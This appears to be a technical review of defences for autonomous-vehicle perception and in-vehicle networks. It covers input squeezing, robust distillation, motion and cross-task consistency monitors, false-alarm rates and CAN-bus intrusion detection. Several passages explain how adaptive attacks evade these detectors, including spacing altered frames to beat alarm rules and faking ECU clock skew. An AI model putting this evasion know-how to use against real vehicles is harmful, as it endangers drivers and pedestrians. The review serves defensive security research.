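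score(x) = max over k of ‖p(x) − p(s_k(x))‖₁,

where the norm adds up the absolute differences. The score runs from 0, for identical answers, to 2, for complete confidence in two different classes. The operator sets the alarm threshold from normal images alone, so that no more than about 5% of them exceed it. With that setting, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

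For steering, the score becomes the difference between two predicted angles. Deng and colleagues rounded each colour to 16 levels and applied a small median filter. With a threshold of 0.01, the detector caught nearly every attack but also flagged 40% of normal frames. The best threshold was 0.05, which caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of normal frames. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, that is an average of three false alarms every two seconds, so a car could not brake on each one.

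Those rates are for attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Xu and colleagues argued that squeezing would also make the task considerably harder for an attacker who knew all about it, but they could not guarantee that such an attacker would fail and called for further work. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) built an adaptive attack that searched for images the network misreads in the same way before and after squeezing. Because colour rounding makes gradients useless, they left it out of the gradient calculation and checked its effect on each candidate image. The attack succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 photograph they tried. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, and a lower score means the detector rates an image as more normal.

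Squeezing did force the attacker to change images more. On CIFAR-10 the average straight-line distance from the original image rose from about 0.21 to 0.60, which is still too small to see. On digits it rose from 1.38 to 4.76, and in Papernot and McDaniel's tests one digit starts turning into another at a distance of 5. He and colleagues call both distances very small, but the changes to the digits seem large enough that a person might well notice them. Squeezing suits digits because they are already almost black and white, whereas road images are much more like the CIFAR-10 photographs.

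An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it, because the original detection rate depended heavily on one setting of the attack. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class has to win, in Carlini and Wagner's attack. A larger margin tends to keep the image in the wrong class after squeezing. No targeted attack got past the CIFAR-10 detector with κ at 10, the value in Xu and colleagues' tests, but at least 94% did with κ at 50, with a typical change of 9 or 10 brightness steps out of 255.

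The same weakness should apply to steering. The detector raises an alarm when the two angles differ by more than 0.05, so a change that moves both by 0.3 in the same direction would go undetected. Deng and colleagues did not test such a change, so their 78% applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

### Monitoring the graphics processor

The fourth defence monitors the computer rather than the image. Deng and colleagues reasoned that malicious software that calculates a new change for every frame will slow the network down and load the graphics processor. The two attacks that do this raised memory use by about 50% on Epoch and 10–18% on the other networks, and processor use by 17–36%. The universal changes added about 1% to processor use and at most 2% to memory use, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. The generated per-frame changes were almost as hard to detect.

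The study measures load but does not set an alarm threshold or report how often a monitor would raise false alarms as other software in the car starts and stops. The monitor can detect only work done on the car's own processor, and an attack prepared elsewhere adds almost no load there.

The two attacks that distillation weakened and the load monitor could detect were too slow to keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second, which produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. On the desktop graphics card used in the tests, the gradient-step attack added at least 42 milliseconds per frame, and the optimisation attack added more than 100. The universal changes, which need no calculation during the drive, got past both defences. Faster hardware would make the two slow attacks more practical, but it would not help defend against the universal changes.

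### What the 2020 study assumed

Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker has already installed malicious software, for example through a remote update, and can alter each image between the camera and the network. Their results therefore have little bearing on stickers or altered road signs. Like Chernikova and colleagues, who made a similar assumption, they expect subtle changes to escape notice better than crude ones, which a driver would see on the car's display. That is reasonable for a car whose driver can see the camera picture, but less so for a car with no driver. Under the same assumption about access, a defence that kept unauthorised software out of the path between the camera and the network would stop all five attacks.

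The team did not adapt any of its five attacks to a defence. It considered He and colleagues' attack on feature squeezing but decided against it because producing one altered digit took 20 to 30 seconds, which the team judged unrealistic for attacking a car in real time. That reasoning applies to attacks that must start again with every frame, but not to universal changes or trained generators. A universal change, the type used in two of the study's five attacks, can take days to compute but then needs no further computation to use. A generator is slow to train, but the training is finished before the drive begins.

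Because each defence missed some attacks, Deng and colleagues recommend using several together. An earlier test by He and colleagues combined three detectors on CIFAR-10 and counted an image as caught if any one of them flagged it. The average change an attacker needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. Images built to fool one detector often fooled another too, in up to 96% of cases. Defences that catch different standard attacks may still share a weakness that an adaptive attacker can find.

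### A 2025 comparison on a driver-assistance system

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran similar tests on newer networks and defences, but did not test distillation. They used the network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. They trained YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, to find stop signs. For the distance task, they altered the part of each video frame that shows the vehicle ahead.

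The strongest attack made vehicles within 20 metres appear, on average, 34 metres further away than they were. The table gives the average error in metres under that attack, where a positive number means the network overestimated the distance and a negative number means it underestimated it.

| Defence | Vehicle at 0–20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Median filter | 25.6 | 2.2 |
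| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −21.3 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 |

The two simplifications from feature squeezing did little at close range, where an error is most dangerous. The test used them to clean the image rather than to raise an alarm, so the result doesn't measure how well a squeezing detector would work. Random resizing and padding helped a great deal at close range but made distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres nearer than they were, which could cause needless braking. A diffusion model, an image generator that can reconstruct a clean picture from a damaged one, did well at both ranges but took one to two seconds per image. A car at motorway speed covers 30 to 60 metres in that time.

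Chen and colleagues conclude that no single defence is enough and that adversarial training offers the best balance, since it adds no delay. They also report that the adversarially trained network failed badly with plain random noise on a vehicle 60 to 80 metres away, with an average error of −43 metres. This figure is hard to interpret because the same network stayed within 1.5 metres under the other three attacks at that range. Signed averages can also hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

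The stop-sign results are less informative. The attack that did the most damage to distance estimates left the detector's score at 95%, while random noise lowered it to 70%. An attack that searches for the most harmful change should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size. Either this attack was limited to much smaller changes or its search failed, so a good score against it is weak evidence that a defence works. The images for the whole study also came from attacks on undefended networks, so Chen and colleagues, like Deng's team five years earlier, did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

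### Robust distillation

Distillation is still used as a defence, but in a different form. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) asked whether a small student network inherits resistance to attack from its teacher. Small networks are useful in cars, whose computers have limited power, but adversarial training works better on large networks.

Their baseline was ordinary distillation at a temperature of 30, from a teacher trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the students classified over 93% of clean images correctly, but their accuracy fell to 0.0% under a standard attack of 20 gradient steps. The next teacher had been adversarially trained and was 44.5% accurate under attack. A small student distilled from it using only clean images was 38.2% accurate under attack. Distillation can therefore transfer robustness from a teacher, but it did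 not produce any when the teacher had no adversarial training.

Even the transfer is unreliable. A larger teacher with slightly better robustness, 45.8%, produced a student with only 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, a teacher with 28.4% produced one with 1.3%. Goldblum and colleagues therefore added adversarial examples to the student's own training. With teacher T, student S, both at temperature t, and correct label y, their loss for image x is

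α t² · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) ) + (1 − α) · ℓ( S(x), y ),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, ℓ is the usual classification loss, α balances the two terms, and δ is a change within the allowed limit that an attack finds against the student. The teacher sees the clean image and the student sees the attacked one, so the student learns to give the answer that the teacher would have given without the attack. This student reached 50.2% under attack, more than its teacher. The gain has a price in clean accuracy, which was 76.5% for the robust teacher and 94.8% for the ordinary one.

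Robust distillation is thus a kind of adversarial training with a better source of labels, and it shares most of the costs. It is also sensitive to the choice of teacher, for reasons that Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace to training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. In a simplified case with two classes, let s be the student's score for the correct class, positive when it is right, and let p be the teacher's confidence in that class. The student's loss is

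p · log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^s).

If the teacher's prediction is confident, p is close to 1 and the loss keeps falling as s grows. A student that cannot represent the feature behind that confidence can then lower its loss only by memorising accidental details of the image, which an attacker can exploit. If the teacher's prediction is evenly split, with p = 1/2, the loss is lowest at s = 0, so memorising those details does not lower it.

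On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung compared a teacher that was confident on difficult images with one that was unsure about them. Across five methods of robust distillation, students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 50.6% for students of the unsure one. Across a wider group of teachers, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. A developer who picks the teacher with the best published score may therefore end up with a worse network in the car.

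Newer variants still rely on adversarial examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, attack the student during training as before, but also train it on slightly altered images that the teacher classifies at least as well as the originals. They report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MMT-ARD*, use two teachers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, for vision-language models, a type that some driving systems build on. Their main student was 49.3% accurate when each pixel could change by one brightness step out of 255, but only 12.9% accurate at four steps. They claim a robustness improvement of 4.32 percentage points in the abstract, but their results table shows a gain of 0.34 points at one step and a slight loss at four. None of these methods has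 been shown to protect a steering network, and accuracy near 50% on small images under attack would not be a good reason to trust one.

### Language descriptions as the teacher

LAMDA, the August 2026 method described in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, avoids adversarial examples in training altogether. Its teacher is text. A vision-language model describes training images of each sign, for instance as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A text encoder then turns the descriptions, and separately the names of the signs, into fixed lists of numbers. The sign classifier trains on the loss

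L = L_class + λ · L_align + μ · L_name.

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. L_align pulls the network's internal features for an image towards the description of the correct sign and away from the others. L_name supplies soft labels based on how similar the signs' names are, which resemble the soft labels in defensive distillation. After training, the developer discards the text and keeps a normal classifier that runs as fast as before.

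The tests covered German and American signs, four network designs and attacks with shadows, light and printed patches. LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations. The largest gain on German signs was 12.5 percentage points, from 61.4% to 73.9% under the shadow attack, and the largest on American signs was 13.2 points, from 42.3% to 55.5% under the light attack. Some gains were as small as one point. When the team replaced the sign descriptions with irrelevant text for one network, its accuracy under the shadow attack fell to 6.4 points below that of the undefended version, which is good evidence that the content of the descriptions contributes to the effect.

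Each of the nine other defences in the comparison lowered accuracy in at least one case. Some of those results may be due more to the set-up than to the defence. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image, lowered one network's accuracy on clean American signs by 72 points but had almost no effect on the accuracy of a closely related network. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training, the most important alternative, because every method had to train on clean images only.

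The tests used attack images made against two other, fixed networks and showed them unchanged to the networks under test. Gradient masking therefore cannot explain the gains, because the attacks never used the defended networks' gradients. But attacks made this way are also weak, and networks with no defence still classified between 41% and 76% of the altered signs correctly. An attacker with access to the network under test could search for changes that work on it in particular, and accuracy might then be far below 73.9%.

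With LAMDA, all four networks reached 99.99% on clean German signs, although they had started at between 96.0% and 99.5%. Such a uniform result is worth checking, which the published code should make possible. The test with a real speed-limit sign was also limited. Its 16 readings came from four networks tested on one sign at four distances, the longest 4.6 metres, and a moving car has to read a sign from much further away.

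## Monitors that check what the vehicle perceives

Distillation is meant to make a network give the right answer on an altered image. A monitor has the more modest aim of raising an alarm when the input looks manipulated, since the network may still be wrong. Choosing how the car should respond, such as by slowing down or switching to a simpler controller, is a separate problem. Some monitors, such as feature squeezing, examine one image at a time. Others check whether the network's output agrees with physics, earlier frames or another sensor. Both types have caught nearly all attacks by people who did not know about them. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the monitor, have beaten many of them, and the monitor that did best against such attacks used information that the attacker could not change.

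### Traces of tampering in one image

A change that people cannot see might still leave a pattern that natural images lack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors that other researchers had recently built on this idea. Three train a second network to tell normal images from adversarial ones. Three use principal component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of basic patterns and can show when the mixture is unusual. The other four either apply different statistical tests or check how the network's answer changes when they blur the image or add randomness.

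Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. When Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to each detector, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the detectors gives the classifier an extra class, "adversarial", and trains it on examples of attacks. On images of digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and had to change the images only about 10% more than without the detector. A similar design with a separate detection network caught 98% of attacks by an unaware attacker but none by an attacker who knew about it, who had to change the images by about the same extra amount.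 On CIFAR-10, both designs did poorly even against an unaware attacker, flagging 40% of normal images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

These two detectors failed because each is a neural network with its own adversarial examples. The attacker has to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, and such images were almost as close to the original as those that fooled the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the features thought to identify adversarial examples came from particular attacks. They also warn that the most obvious way of adapting an attack to a detector often works badly, which can make the detector look much stronger than it is.

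Researchers still build detectors of this type. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for vision-language models that drive. The detector divides each image into blocks, uses a network to reconstruct each block, and measures the errors. Large errors concentrated in one area suggest a patch, which the system covers in grey. Errors spread across the image suggest faint noise, and the system responds by adding corrective words to the model's instructions. On a benchmark of attacks on driving models, the reported F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is 73.94%. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about a quarter of the attacks, and about a quarter of its alarms would be false. On the road, where almost every image is normal, a far larger share of its alarms would be false.

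### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In 2022 Florian Tramèr gave a more general reason to doubt detectors than the 2017 failures, which could have been specific to those ten early designs. He proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although one too slow to be practical.

Suppose a system f either labels an image or rejects it as suspicious. It labels every normal image x correctly, and it either correctly labels or rejects any altered image within distance ε of x. We can use f to build a classifier g that never rejects. Given an image x′, g searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives that image.

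If x′ lies within ε/2 of a normal image x, the search always finds something, because x itself is in range and f accepts it. Any other image z that the search might find satisfies

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so f must either reject z or label it correctly. The classifier g is therefore right on every image altered by up to ε/2.

Nobody could run g, because there are far too many images to search. But the proof can be used to check published claims. If a detector stopped every attack that changes pixels by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, there would have to be a perfect classifier for changes of up to 8 steps. Small networks trained with robust distillation classify only about half of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. If a paper reports near-perfect detection, the attacks used to test the detector were therefore probably too weak, although the result could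 also imply a major advance in classification.

Despite this result, a detector can be useful if it forces attackers to make larger changes. Information from outside the image, such as readings from a speed sensor that the attacker cannot reach, may make both detection and classification easier.

### PercepGuard: does a person move like a person?

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard, a monitor that uses each object's movement rather than its pixels. Suppose an attacker makes the object detector label the car ahead as a person. The box around the car is still wide, and it stays in the middle of the picture while both vehicles travel at 40 miles per hour. A real pedestrian's box would be tall and narrow and would soon slide out of view.

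PercepGuard works as follows:

1. The car's existing software detects an object, labels it and follows it from frame to frame.
2. For each frame t, PercepGuard takes the box b_t, described by the position of its centre, its height and its width, and updates a running summary of the motion, g_t = R(b_t, g_{t−1}). R is a recurrent network, a type suited to sequences.
3. A final layer turns g_t into a probability for each class, such as car, bus or pedestrian.
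4. Once it has seen enough frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if its most likely class differs from the detector's label.

Five frames were enough for the monitor to reach good accuracy. The team equates this with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but its driving videos had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered nearly a full second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the monitor might need more frames at the higher rate.

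The team attacked PercepGuard by adding patches that turned cars into pedestrians.

| Attacker and monitor | Videos | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the monitor | Real driving | 99.6–100% |
| Adapted attack, large patch | Real driving | 85.7% |
| Adapted attack on more than half the picture | Real driving | 42.4% |
| Adapted attack, monitor also uses speeds | Simulated | 99.4% |
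| Same, attacker also controls LiDAR and speed sensor | Simulated | 72.7% |

The adapted attacks evaded the monitor by changing the shape of the box as well as the label. A car ahead that keeps a constant distance hardly moves in the picture, and neither does a pedestrian seen from a stopped vehicle, so a tall, narrow box is enough to make the car's motion look like a pedestrian's. Giving the monitor the vehicle's own speed removes this ambiguity, because a pedestrian cannot keep pace with a vehicle at 40 miles per hour. The speed sensor mattered more than the LiDAR. PercepGuard caught 98% of attacks when the attacker controlled the camera and the LiDAR, compared with 85% when the attacker controlled the camera and the speed sensor. A monitor can estimate how fast an object is approaching from the growth of its box, but it can't get the vehicle's own speed from the box.

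The improvement from 85.7% to 99.4% does not isolate the contribution of speed, because the simulated videos were a different test with three classes of object instead of five. False alarms were also more common in simulation, at about 8% of objects compared with 5% on real videos.

Man and colleagues then tried the attacks on real roads and in a car park, with a screen on the back of the vehicle ahead or a projector in the car behind. PercepGuard, now using speed, caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. It caught all the adapted patches, apparently because real lighting and movement made the boxes jump about. But these patches corresponded to the smallest size in the computer tests, at which PercepGuard had caught 98.7% of adapted attacks even without using speed. The road tests are encouraging but don't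 show how well PercepGuard handles larger patches.

### Motion checks on LiDAR objects

A similar check can expose false objects in LiDAR data, which an attacker can create by sending fake laser echoes. The monitor uses earlier scans and the car's own movement to predict where each cluster of points should be now. A vehicle injected into a single scan has no matching points in the scan from a tenth of a second earlier, when a real vehicle would have been nearby. In their review of earlier work, Man and colleagues mention another test, which checks whether a supposed object hides what lies behind it, as a solid object must.

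The motion check is weaker against a false object that the attacker can sustain over many scans and move plausibly. Checks between sensors are also sensitive to timing. If camera images arrive a few frames later than the LiDAR scans, the two sensors will give different positions for every moving object, even when neither is under attack.

### Agreement between two perception tasks

A car can also compare two networks that read the same image for different purposes. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, did this with an object detector, which draws boxes, and a segmentation network, which traces the outline of each object. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap enough. If the networks report N_det and N_seg objects, of which M match, the scores are

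C_det = M / N_det, C_seg = M / N_seg, and C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg).

The monitor raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold. If the detector finds ten objects and the segmentation network finds eight, and six match, C is 0.67.

The team tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 road images, using an attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255. It scored each pair by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC exceeded 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar designs. An attack on one network also affected the other but caused different mistakes, so the two disagreed more than if the second had been unaffected.

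Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that tries to fool both networks in the same way. Attacked images then scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.1 or less when the attack targeted one network and 0.91 for clean images. The monitor still achieved an AUC of 0.95 when the attack put the greatest weight on agreement. However, the team says its attack could be improved, and judging by the reported accuracy figures, it seems to have tried the attack on only one pair of networks, which had different designs.

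The attack was also unusually hard to carry out, because it disrupted detection across the whole image and then had to make the two networks' errors match. A real attacker may only want to hide one pedestrian. Suppose both networks normally find the same 20 objects and the attack removes one from the detector's list. C_det is then 19/19 and C_seg is 19/20, so C is 0.97, which is above the average for clean images. If the pedestrian disappears from both lists, C is 1. The monitor should do better in scenes with few objects, and the team reports that it detected a physical patch that made a network miss traffic signs. But on a crowded street, a score for each object or area would be safer than one for the whole image.

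### The 2025 drone study

The strongest adaptive test of consistency checks is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which attacks drones that follow a person. It uses umbrellas printed with patterns that make the drone's tracking software draw too small a box around its target. The drone then calculates that the person has moved away and flies closer. *FlyTrap* tests the plain attack against three monitors and, for two of them, also tests versions modified to evade the monitor. The table gives averages over four tracking networks.

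| Monitor | Alarms in normal tracking | Plain attack detected | Adapted attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard caught 99.0% of attacks in earlier driving tests. The new setting and new type of attack lowered its detection rate to 60.7%, and adapting the attacks to evade it lowered the rate further, to 2.8%. On one of the four trackers, it caught no adapted attacks. The adapted attacks were about as strong as the originals on three trackers and stronger on the fourth.

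VOGUES, a monitor introduced by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, checks whether an object has the expected parts and whether they move naturally. For a person, it estimates the positions of the limbs and follows them over time. Its detection rate of 52.4% looks much better than PercepGuard's, but it also raised an alarm on 66.3% of frames in which a person held up an ordinary umbrella. The adapted attack therefore looked less suspicious than a harmless umbrella, and a threshold strict enough to catch it would make the drone useless on a rainy day. (Xie and colleagues had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its inventors had not released it, so the original might do somewhat better.)

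Muller and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks on VOGUES would need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on tracking. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who must keep the changes faint, but it matters much less for one who can print any pattern on an umbrella large enough to hide behind.

The third monitor, VisionGuard, checks for sudden changes in the vehicle's own movement. It missed the attack at every threshold the team tried, including some that caused false alarms during normal flight. The attack pulls the drone in smoothly, so there is no sudden change to detect. This result is based on a few short simulated flights and is the weakest of the three, but the explanation for the failure is convincing.

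### How far the drone results carry over to cars

Several things made the monitors' task harder on the drone than it would be on a car. PercepGuard is meant to catch objects with the wrong label, but the drone attack leaves the target correctly labelled as a person, so the attacker only has to keep the box roughly the shape of a person. Xie and colleagues also ran PercepGuard without speed data, an input that had made the largest difference in its inventors' tests. Their attacker had full knowledge of the tracking network and the monitor, and could aim a large surface at the camera. A car usually tracks many objects at once, and many cars also have radar or LiDAR, which measure distance directly.

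The adapted attacks were also limited to video. The team flew real drones and successfully attacked three commercial models, but those tests did not include the monitors. Nobody has shown a printed pattern that fools both a driving network and a consistency monitor on a real road.

An attacker can design false motion to look plausible. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, covered a vehicle with a fixed pattern that looks different from different angles. As a self-driving car passes, its perception network places the patterned vehicle a little further out of position in each frame, as if that vehicle were cutting in. When patterns were tested on new scenes, the false shift averaged 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three frames and caused hard braking in 55–62% of cases. The best pattern made for particular scenes caused hard braking in 87.5% of cases.

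Ju and colleagues added the pattern digitally to recorded driving data and did not test any monitor. They found that a pattern made for one network hardly worked on another. But PercepGuard seems unlikely to catch this attack, because the object is labelled "car" and moves like one. A comparison with LiDAR should do better, since the laser would show that the vehicle had stayed in its lane.

### AD² and the argument from physical difficulty

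The monitors above need labels and boxes, which an end-to-end driving network may not produce. *AD²*, from February 2026, presents a detector that needs only the camera images. The study first measured how much damage attacks on the camera can do by running two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a busy 1.1-kilometre route in a simulator. It used the sound and electromagnetic attacks mentioned earlier, which blur the images or add coloured strips, and a digital attack that inserts faint traces of objects that are not there.

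The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Interfuser's score rose to 100 under three of the nine interference settings, because without an attack it had driven so cautiously that it ran out of time. Smaller differences like this one can't be distinguished from chance, because the results come from a single route.

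The detector takes images from three cameras at two successive moments. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One module then compares the cameras' overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. The detector labels the result as normal, blur, interference or false objects. On 4,450 test samples it made no mistakes, and it took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

The perfect score is less impressive because the detector had trained on the same three attacks, although on a different route. It may have learned what blur and coloured strips look like rather than what consistent images look like. An older detector built for ordinary image classification got 98.1% on the same test, which suggests that comparing images across cameras and over time adds little here. Methods that learn only from normal images could reliably distinguish only the blur. There is therefore no evidence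 yet that a detector of this kind would notice an attack it had not trained on.

*AD²* assumes an attacker who does not know about the detector. It argues that an adaptive attack would be hard because it would need very precise patterns of sound or electromagnetic waves, which background noise would disturb. This argument has some merit, because it is difficult to control individual pixels with a loudspeaker, and real-world disturbance did spoil the adapted attacks in the PercepGuard road tests.

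But the argument covers only two of the three attacks. The third changes the image digitally, so the attacker controls every pixel exactly. An attacker using sound or interference may not need precision. The detector learned to recognise particular forms of blur and interference, and a different strength or pattern might evade it while still harming the driving. The study could easily have tested a range of settings in a simulator. An attacker can also choose a different method, and the drone study shows that a printed pattern can be both precise and practical. The physical argument is a reason to expect some attacks to be harder to adapt, but an adaptive test is still needed.

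### False alarms at 20 frames a second

A monitor that checks 20 frames a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, a common setting in research, means one false alarm every second. A rate of 0.1% still gives 72 an hour. At that lower rate, if a car met one attack in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be 720,000 false alarms for each real attack, and the driver would have learned to ignore the warning long before the attack came.

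*AD²* had no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour. Ruling out a rate above one an hour would take over 200,000 normal samples without a false alarm, from many kinds of road and weather.

PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate is per object, not per frame, but it is still high. The driving videos used to measure it contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or about two new objects a second. If the rate held for all of them, PercepGuard would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

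The AUC does not show this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no car could use. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width. A monitor with an AUC of 0.95, the figure for the adaptive attack on task agreement, would then catch about 75% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 22% at a rate of 0.1%. With an AUC of 0.999, it would catch 90% at the 0.1% rate.

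The usual remedy is to require several flagged frames before raising an alarm. If errors in different frames are independent and each has probability p, then k errors in a row have probability pᵏ.

| Flagged frames in a row | False alarms at p = 5% | False alarms at p = 0.1% | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 an hour | 72 an hour | none |
| 2 | 180 an hour | one in 14 hours | 0.05 s |
| 3 | 9 an hour | one in 14,000 hours | 0.1 s |
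| 5 | one in 44 hours | practically none | 0.2 s |

The 0.2-second delay is small, about 6 metres of travel at motorway speed. Missed attacks are a more serious problem. A monitor that flags 75% of attacked frames will flag all five frames in a given run only 24% of the time, although an attack that lasts several seconds contains many such runs.

The table's figures are also too optimistic because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. Low sun or an odd reflection that confuses the monitor in one frame will probably still be there in the next ten. If false alarms come in long runs, waiting for five frames removes few of them. Finding out how many it removes requires measuring false alarms per hour of continuous driving, which none of these studies reports.

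An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid attacking consecutive frames. In the *AD²* simulations, blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 36. A monitor that requires even two flagged frames in a row would never raise an alarm, even if it recognised every blurred frame. Counting flags within a longer period works better. A rule that requires two flags within any 12 frames would catch this attack, but would also raise a false alarm about every 75 minutes when p is 0.1% and errors are independent. When Man and colleagues applied two older single-frame detectors to whole videos, using the share of flagged frames also worked better than using the longest unbroken run. The attacker can respond by spacing the altered frames further apart. The monitor then needs a longer period and produces more false alarms, but an attack that alters fewer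 frames should also do less harm.

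## Intrusion detection on the in-vehicle network

A driving system's decisions reach the steering and brakes as messages on the CAN bus. An attacker who has taken over one control unit on that bus can forge such messages without deceiving a camera. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that looks for these forgeries by checking the messages' timing, voltage or contents. Researchers have evaded published detectors of all three types, though evasion is harder here than with images because an attacker has little to alter in a CAN message and little time to alter it. An IDS cannot detect an attack in which a misleading road sign makes a car brake, because every message on the bus is genuine.

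### How the CAN bus works

A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and some error-checking bits. The identifier describes the contents but not the sender. In *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (2016), Cho and Shin give the example of one identifier for wheel speeds and another for temperatures. Every unit on the bus receives every message and uses those it needs.

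The identifier also sets the priority, and the lowest number always takes precedence when units start sending at once. Each unit transmits its identifier bit by bit and reads the bus back. A 0 overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 and reads a 0 stops and tries again later. For example, the 11-bit identifiers 32 (00000100000) and 85 (00001010101) match for four bits, and the unit sending 85 drops out at the fifth.

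The bus lacks cryptographic authentication, which is hard to add because the eight bytes in a message leave little room for an authentication code and cheap processors have to send and check messages in real time. Authentication also fails against an attacker with full control of a unit, who can read the secret keys in its memory.

Cho and Shin distinguish three attacks. In a fabrication attack, a hijacked unit sends extra messages under another unit's identifier. In a suspension attack, a unit stops sending. Both change how often a message appears, which is easy to detect. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences one unit and sends its messages from another unit at the usual rate. The researchers who remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee needed a masquerade attack to control its brakes, because when they only added false messages, the car switched off the collision-prevention system they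 were trying to use.

### Message timing

Cho and Shin used small errors in each unit's clock to detect a masquerade. Most CAN messages are periodic, and each unit times them with its own quartz crystal, which runs slightly fast or slow. This error, the clock skew, is nearly constant for each unit. In a 2013 Honda Accord, two messages from one unit both had a skew of 78.4 parts per million, and two from another had 199.8. For a message sent every 20 milliseconds, the difference between these skews is about 2.4 millionths of a second per message, which is too small to measure reliably from one message but adds up over time.

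The detector therefore works in batches of 20 messages. After time t, it compares the accumulated timing offset O with the steady drift it expects from the unit's skew S:

O = S · t + e.

The remainder e stays near zero while the same unit is sending. If another unit takes over, the drift changes and e grows. To turn e into an alarm, the detector keeps a running sum,

L ← max( 0, L + (e − μ)/σ − κ ),

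where μ and σ are the normal average and spread of e, and κ is the size of deviation to ignore. A second sum tracks deviations in the other direction, and the alarm sounds when either exceeds 5. Cho and Shin set κ to 5 as well. A single error nine standard deviations above average then raises L to 4, and the next normal batch returns it to zero. An error of seven standard deviations in every batch adds 2 each time, so the third batch triggers the alarm. For a message sent every 20 milliseconds, that takes 1.2 seconds.

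The method had a false-positive rate of 0.055% in tests on a prototype and real cars, but it works only for periodic messages. More fundamentally, *Cloaking the Clock* (2017) showed that an attacker who controls a unit can fake its skew. The detector estimates skew from message arrival times, which the attacker can shift by changing when the unit sends, even though the attacker cannot change the unit's crystal.

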